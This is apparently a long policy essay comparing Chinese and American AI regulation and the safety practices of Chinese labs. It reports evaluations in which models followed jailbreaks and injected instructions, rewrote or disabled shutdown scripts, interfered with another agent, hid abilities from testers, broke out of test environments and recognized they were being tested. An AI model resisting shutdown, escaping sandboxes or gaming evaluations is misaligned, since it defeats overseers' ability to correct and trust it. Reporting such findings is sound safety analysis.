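The 2023 rules were milder than the draft but still binding, and they came out when China felt furthest behind. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to assess its safety and file it with the CAC, which in practice works like a license. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 and couldn't open it to everyone until the end of August. Google, which was also trailing OpenAI, released Bard that spring without asking any regulator.

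A 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires the developer to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making a model that refuses everything.

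The 31 risks include undermining socialist values, discrimination, stealing trade secrets and violating people's privacy, but not loss of control. The rules also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a lab can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything. Regulators added that exemption, among other changes, between the draft and the final version.

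The CAC enforces the rules on content. Singer and Sheehan describe specialized teams that audit companies, mainly to check how their models answer politically sensitive questions. The CAC accepted filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Because the rules took effect in mid-August 2023, that year's total covers only four and a half months, and the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20.

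Newer rules show that the government can make large companies withdraw existing features. In April 2026, the CAC issued measures on chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. According to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down custom agents in Doubao and Qwen, two of the most popular AI apps in China, by 15 July, when the measures took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users who lost their chat histories protested.

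No federal rule on chatbots has required a leading American company to do anything like this. But companion chatbots contribute little to the race for the most capable models, so restricting them hardly weakened China's position against the United States. Requiring every lab to spend two months testing a new frontier model would be a much harder choice for a country eight months behind.

### Rules about severe risks

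China's main documents on loss of control are three frameworks from TC260, a national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. The first, released in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a declaration. The second framework, released a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

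*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's usual focus on the content AI gives people. The framework also called for guidelines on catastrophic risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang et al., 2025) builds on that call to propose emergency measures.

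TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments and into real computer systems to get better scores. The last of these closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face two months earlier.

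The same document makes promoting innovation its first priority. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new technology under supervision with some room for mistakes. It also lists foreign export controls among AI's safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. An official who takes that list literally could justify a crash program to build more AI by calling it a safety measure.

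None of the frameworks is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in a television interview that the third one is a guide, not a mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company (reprinted in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Because Chinese companies depend on officials' goodwill, this gives the framework some force, though outsiders can't tell how much.

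The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are similar. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions meant to speed up development and strengthen security at the same time. China's State Council presented them as part of its campaign to spread AI through the economy.

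The closest thing to a binding duty is MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which China issued in a final trial version in April 2026. Companies and universities that develop AI must set up an ethics committee or hire one to confirm that the technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the social order under the party. Unlike the 2023 rules, the measures cover development as well as release. But a company that appoints its own committee is largely checking itself, as American labs also do.

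China also has no government body for testing AI models comparable to those in Britain and the United States. The China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to their safety institutes, mainly represents the country abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found few signs that the association would test models in China, although some of its members do so.

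One such member, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a ranking of AI risks in November 2025. It rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though enormous, was unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. The think tank also noted that Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

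The consequences are visible in the models. In late 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group critical of Beijing, used a three-year-old trick to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, and both gave him instructions for making anthrax and explosives. OpenAI had fixed the same weakness long before, and closed his team's accounts after a single attempt. The test was small and informal, but a government that audits chatbots for their views on Taiwan could easily have audited them for this weakness too.

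The cycle that Singer and Sheehan describe is mostly in how tightly China controls information and powerful companies. China had no binding tests for severe risks when it felt confident in 2021, so it had none to relax when it felt behind in 2023. Its record shows that it keeps the rules it cares about most when it is behind, but not what it would do with rules on losing control of AI.

### Xi's speech and the planned law

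Xi gave loss of control more prominence in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control, and for constantly improving the measures against losing it. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati writes that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She isn't sure he means the same thing as Western safety researchers, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

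Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, gives an explanation consistent with Singer and Sheehan's. She writes that officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Beijing takes it more seriously now that the models are approaching the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address other countries' worries. If she is right, that is an argument against export controls, because a China that stayed further behind would presumably have stayed less interested in safety.

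The dates only partly support Lu's explanation. The first framework, from September 2024, described AI competing with people for control when China still felt behind. Her explanation also doesn't distinguish between China's distance from the leader and the power of its own models, which usually change together. Officials may have become more worried simply because the models can now do more harm. If so, officials in a China with weaker models would worry later, but those models could also do less harm.

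China also has diplomatic reasons to sound careful. Xi used the speech to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. China's legislature ratified the organization's founding agreement on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Colville notes that an official commentary on the second framework said the framework would win foreign trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

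A law would be better evidence than a speech, but as of 4 November 2026 China had no national AI law, according to Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but by late 2025 the legislature's plans had become vaguer. The justice minister promised faster work in the spring of 2026, and the NDRC did so twice more that year. The NDRC says it wants safety standards that cover an AI system's whole life, which would have to include the period before release. But the NDRC's main job is economic growth, and its influence over AI policy grew when China was trying to catch up, so its law may promote AI as much as restrain it.

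Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at a state academy who led the drafting of a model AI law, has proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. That power would matter a great deal for the risk of losing control of AI. But AI Safety in China reports that Zhou sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers that the country needs a comprehensive AI law yet.

The government has moved faster to keep AI technology in China. In July 2026, officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would have to register before exporting any of them and could not export models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data, according to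 *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week.

These controls fit the idea that confidence leads to stricter rules, since a country guards technology it thinks is worth stealing. But they are weak evidence of concern about safety, because a criminal abroad could still misuse the restricted models through websites and apps, which foreigners could still use, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

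### How the leader regulates

The United States has led the AI race throughout, but its rules have changed several times, so a state's position does not by itself determine how cautious it is. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His successor, Trump, revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

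Trump still resists regulation, and Bloomberg quoted him in November 2026 as telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His administration has nevertheless restricted access to some of the country's best models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had promised a voluntary system, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the country now has licensing in practice.

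Neither country looks consistently more careful than the other. China has far more binding rules on AI, and a company there needs the state's approval to offer a chatbot to the public. The United States has gone further on severe risks. Its government has pulled working frontier models from the market, and a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. No government in China is known to have withdrawn a frontier model because it was too dangerous.

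Both governments have tended to act when AI gains a new ability that frightens them. China regulated recommendation algorithms once they were choosing the news for hundreds of millions of people, and chatbots within months of ChatGPT. The American restrictions in 2026 followed a jump in AI's ability to hack computers, which also alarmed China's security minister. Fear of new abilities explains the timing of the rules in both countries better than whether the country was ahead or behind. Being ahead or behind seems to have more influence on how strict the rules are, as it probably did when the CAC softened its draft in 2023.

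A trailing state may even have an advantage in regulating its labs, since it can watch the leader's accidents before it has its own. China's third framework already draws on an accident that looks very much like one at OpenAI. But Chinese labs talked regulators out of an impossible rule in 2023, and they could try to do the same with a sensible one. The argument that failing to develop is the greatest threat would be most persuasive just after the country fell further behind.

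## What Chinese labs short of compute have done about safety

Chinese AI labs are companies that trail their American rivals and answer to the government whose behavior people are trying to predict when they argue about export controls. DeepSeek's behavior is therefore a much closer guide to China's than xAI's is. Chinese labs are also short of chips, which the trailing American companies never were.

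For years these labs published very little about safety, and outside testers often found weak safeguards in their models. Several of the labs became more careful starting in August 2026, although they still had far fewer chips than they wanted.

### What the labs disclosed

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had a result by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The other 13 had some disclosure but no result for that particular model.

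These figures don't show that the other models went untested, because a lab can test a model without publishing the results. China requires safety assessments for public chatbots, but companies submit them to the regulator rather than publish them. Public testing has also been uneven. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 newsletter post, found that the makers of one well-known Chinese safety benchmark had not updated it for about a year and a half. CAICT, a state research institute, was however publishing new results every quarter.

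The 857 releases also include many minor models, since they average about 95 per company and no company has that many flagships. If only 100 of them were powerful enough to need tests for severe risks, and all 31 published results were for those models, the disclosure rate would be 31%. That is much higher than 3.6%, but most of the important models would still have been released without published results.

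American companies have also published safety documentation late or not at all. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety documentation about six weeks later. Google took about three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, and OpenAI published no system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so its figures can't show how much worse Chinese developers are than American ones.

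Failing to publish safety findings matters more in China because most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and alter the models. A company that downloads one takes over the job of making it safe and needs to know what the developer found.

### What outsiders found

The US government's testing center, CAISI, published safety tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It sent them plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. When CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on, agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow them.

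Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did one. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that the model had about as much knowledge useful for making weapons as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused far fewer dangerous requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model seemed less able than the best models to find and exploit software flaws on its own.

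These results fit the idea that trailing labs cut corners, but Chinese models differ a great deal from one another. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests by the company Holistic AI of how well models resist jailbreaks:

| Model | Developer | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | DeepSeek | 87% |
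| Qwen 3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 32% |

MiniMax and Moonshot are both Chinese start-ups that trail the frontier and face the same export controls, yet MiniMax is at the top of the table and Moonshot is near the bottom. Alibaba is far richer than either, and its two models came third and last among the five Chinese ones. A shortage of chips or money can't explain these differences. MiniMax may have scored well because its model learned to refuse from Claude, which Anthropic accuses the company of copying on a very large scale, but nobody has shown that this explains the score.

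Comparisons with American models also mix up the effects of safety training with those of filters added when a model is offered as a service. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services have, and runs open-weight models locally without any. This is a sensible way to measure danger, because someone planning an attack would run an open model without filters. But an open model can then score worse than a closed one even if its developer trained it just as carefully.

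### A change from August 2026

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model was better at finding security flaws than Zhipu had planned, and that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. The weights came out on 28 August, after the announced release date had passed. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of using flaws to break in, it scored 54.4, more than double the previous version's 24.4, though the two American models still did better.

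Zhipu said it had spent two extra weeks on safety assessment, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Its license also requires a security review, but only of organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. This covers the big cloud companies but not a criminal who downloads the weights. The requirement may protect Zhipu's sales as much as it protects security.

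Moonshot went further in October and reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before a planned release of its weights by 4 November, according to Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's launch post as unusually frank about how the company measured and cut the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. He adds that nobody outside the company could check the figures until Moonshot released the weights.

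Tencent announced its Hy4 model on 4 November. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity data in the model's training to make it less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Hy4's 81-page system card includes independent tests of severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. But when Tencent (2026) announced the model, it promised the card only "in the coming days", so by SemiAnalysis's strict standard Hy4 would count as another model with no result at launch. In the same announcement, Tencent described using Hy4 to improve the training of smaller models, as a step toward recursive self-improvement, while its safety section concentrated on cyberattacks and biology.

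DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to test V4 Pro 0813 for severe risks. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August, and Concordia AI published its assessment on 25 November, after people had been using the model for about fifteen weeks (Faisal 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*).

Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed, according to Thorbecke. A company can charge more for a model that nobody else can run, so the decision to keep it closed may have had little to do with safety.

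| Lab | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Extra safety assessment of GLM-5.3 | Before releasing the weights |
| Moonshot | Weaker hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Before releasing the weights |
| Tencent | Less cybersecurity training data for Hy4 | During training |
| Tencent | 81-page system card with outside tests | After the launch announcement |
| DeepSeek | Outside assessment of V4 Pro 0813 | Fifteen weeks after release |
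| Alibaba | Guardrails, and a stronger model kept closed | Ongoing in December 2026 |

Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's cuts are the best evidence of real restraint, because Zhipu gave up two weeks in a fast-moving market and Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability. Publishing a system card requires less sacrifice, but it lets outsiders hold the company to what it wrote.

### How safe DeepSeek's newer models are

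Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance and gave the company no say over the findings. The testers compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, two other Chinese models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

They found V4 Pro 0813 much safer than the April version. Its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. For example, it could help a person find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

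Its safeguards were much weaker under attack. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the extra protections around a model, recovered between 18 and 47 points, but anyone running the weights on their own computers can leave them off. In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails.

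A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested the newer and smaller V4.1 Flash without funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was coming, but in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate test, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere. Fangcun AI also found V4.1 Flash safer than DeepSeek's earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail.

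The leading company's model has resisted shutdown too. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests differ too much to rank the models, but the same instruction mostly fixed the problem in o3.

Both Chinese groups warn that DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested, so they might behave worse in normal use. This could also explain some of the apparent improvement over earlier versions. American models have the same problem. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% for recognizing tests, the highest of any model Neo Research tested. Neo Research's co-founder Clement Neo thinks the difference is that Western labs such as Anthropic have invested heavily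 in research on the problem, while Chinese labs have concentrated on making models more capable.

### What a chip shortage does to safety work

The same safety tests take a larger share of a small lab's computing power than of a large lab's. Suppose thorough safety testing would use 2% of a Chinese lab's computing power each year (an invented figure). An American lab with 3.5 times as much, which is Parrack's estimate, could run the same tests with about 0.6%.

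Either way, the labs lose little progress. By Parrack's figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so a lab that gives up 2% of its computing power slows down by about 1%, or less than four days a year. The American lab loses about one day. The time people take to run the tests and fix what they find probably matters more. Zhipu's extra assessment took two weeks.

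Fangcun AI's work suggests that basic tests also require few resources. A small group ran 34 evaluations in about three weeks through DeepSeek's public service. DeepSeek could easily have run similar tests before releasing its earlier models and published the results, so a lack of chips does little to justify publishing none.

A compute shortage may do more damage to safeguards that run all the time. If filters add 5% to the computing needed for each answer, a lab whose chips are all busy can serve about 5% fewer requests, while a lab with idle chips only pays for the extra electricity. Large-scale safety research, which may involve training many versions of a model, also uses chips that the lab could use to develop new products.

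A lab short of chips should take longer to build a model with dangerous abilities. DeepSeek's lower scores for dangerous abilities are consistent with this, though other things could explain them. But the delay varies by ability. GLM-5.3 outperformed two leading American models at finding security flaws, at a time when Huawei said it could not make enough AI computing equipment for the Chinese market.

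### Why the shortage favors open weights

The compute shortage may affect safety most by encouraging labs to give their models away. Running a model for millions of customers takes a huge number of chips. A lab that publishes the weights lets other people run the model on their own chips, and still gains users and a reputation.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) traces Chinese labs' adoption of open weights to late 2022, when they scrambled to respond to the chip controls and ChatGPT. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) explains that the strategy has lasted because free weights and low prices attract users abroad, who improve and adapt the models, and these improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

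Open release removes most of a developer's controls over a model. A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, block dangerous requests, cut off anyone who misuses the model, and withdraw it altogether. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers of open models have to do more of their safety work earlier, starting with the training data.

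Moonshot and Tencent did roughly what this advice implies. A filter disappears when someone else runs the model, but a model that never learned to write good exploits still can't write them. Someone with enough skill and data could train it to, but that is harder than removing a filter.

Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models when it had plenty of chips, so a chip shortage isn't the only reason to publish them. A trailing company can also use a free model to take customers from a leader that charges for one. Chinese labs have both reasons. If they could buy all the chips they wanted, some would probably serve more customers themselves and keep their best models closed, as Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has already begun to do. This supports part of the argument against export controls, but it isn't evidence of recklessness, since a lab may publish its weights because it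 lacks the chips to serve the model. The risk to other people is the same as if the lab didn't care about them.

More chips would also let the labs train more capable models. Whether the exchange would be good depends on how dangerous those models were and how many the labs still gave away.

### Whether a lab has to see a danger first

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave another reason to think the shortage affects safety. He told reporters in September 2026 that American labs have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may see risks Chinese developers cannot. He therefore suggested that Chinese labs might have to speed up, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026).

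Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs may be seeing more dangerous things because progress there is faster (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). American labs have unreleased models, and Chinese engineers can only guess what those models do.

But Chinese developers were already seeing some of the risks. A month before Xu spoke, Zhipu had held back GLM-5.3 because of a dangerous ability it hadn't expected. A Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University has since tested five leading open-weight models, and Thorbecke reports that it found early signs of behavior that could lead to loss of control. Chinese labs can also learn from accidents at American labs without building equally dangerous systems themselves.

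Xu's remark matters more as a description of how labs behave. The inequality for when a trailing actor gambles uses δ, the actual chance of disaster, but a lab acts on its own estimate of δ. If it has never seen a model do anything alarming, it may treat δ as close to zero and see no reason to be careful.

This matters for export controls. Suppose a leading lab develops a dangerous ability, needs six months to work out good safeguards, and then publishes them. A lab eight months behind can have the safeguards ready before it has the ability, but a lab two months behind would have the ability for four months without them. A wider gap is therefore safer for labs that learn from the leader.

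Suppose the trailing lab doesn't take the danger seriously until it sees the ability in its own model, and then needs six months to develop its own safeguards. It will be exposed for six months whether it is two months behind or eight. Keeping it further behind delays the danger but doesn't reduce it. Speeding up, as Xu suggests, brings the danger forward and gives the lab no more time to prepare.

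The Chinese labs seem to fall between these two cases. Zhipu acted on an ability it had seen itself, but it took two weeks rather than six months, perhaps because other companies had already worked on the same problem.

### Why the labs changed

The labs became more cautious while they were still short of compute. Huawei still could not meet demand in September, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. So a lack of compute does not by itself stop labs from becoming more careful, though they might have become careful sooner, or more careful, with more chips.

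The models did change. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley by matching Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By August, GLM-5.3 was level with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used index of general ability. The timing suggests that the labs became careful because their models had become dangerous. So does the focus of their safety measures, since Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent all concentrated on hacking, an ability that had just improved quickly. This would also explain some of the earlier silence, because a weak chatbot from 2022 didn't need to be tested for its ability to escape human control. It doesn't excuse the release of Kimi K2.5, however, because that model already had a lot of knowledge about weapons.

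The government may also have influenced the labs. Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control in July, a month before Zhipu's delay, and the third safety framework came out in September. Reuters reports that officials are also drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents, and companies that expect strict rules have a reason to prepare. But no published Chinese rule required Moonshot to make its model worse at hacking.

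Foreign customers are another possible reason. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess "systemic risks". Concordia AI used the same term in its title, and the five areas it covers closely match the risks in the EU's code of practice. DeepSeek hasn't given this as its reason, and Chinese safety researchers use a similar list, but such an assessment would help a company that wants European business.

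Embarrassment could also have influenced Tencent. Reuters reported SemiAnalysis's figures in early October, and Tencent published its long system card about a month later. A month is enough time to write a system card, but probably not to plan and train a model on different data, so the bad publicity can explain only part of what Tencent did.

The companies' youth at most partly explains why they have published so few results. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are among the nine companies with so few, and all three are more than twenty years old. MiniMax was founded in 2021, the same year as Anthropic. Youth may matter more for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were founded in 2023, because a new company may not have a safety team.

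### The comparison with xAI and Meta

The Future of Life Institute has graded trailing American and Chinese labs on the same scale. In December 2025, xAI scored 1.17, Zhipu 1.12, Meta 1.10, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98, while the three leading American labs all scored above 2. xAI and Meta had huge numbers of chips and the Chinese labs did not, yet their scores hardly differed. The grades depend heavily on published documents, so they mostly show that trailing labs in both countries told the public little. They are still some of the best evidence that trailing companies in the two countries are alike, whether or not they are short of chips.

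Trailing labs in both countries have also been quicker than the leaders to release the weights of their best models. xAI published the weights of some older Grok models, and Meta built its AI strategy around open weights for several years. OpenAI has also released open models, but not its strongest ones.

The labs, all behind in some sense, then diverged. By July 2026, xAI's grade had fallen and Meta's had risen, and several Chinese labs made new sacrifices for safety that summer and autumn. Zhipu and Moonshot became more careful as their models approached the frontier. This could be because catching up makes a lab safer, or because labs respond to the power of their own models and pay little attention to their place in the race. Telling these explanations apart would require a lab whose models became much more capable while it fell further behind. xAI may be the closest example, and it became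 less careful.
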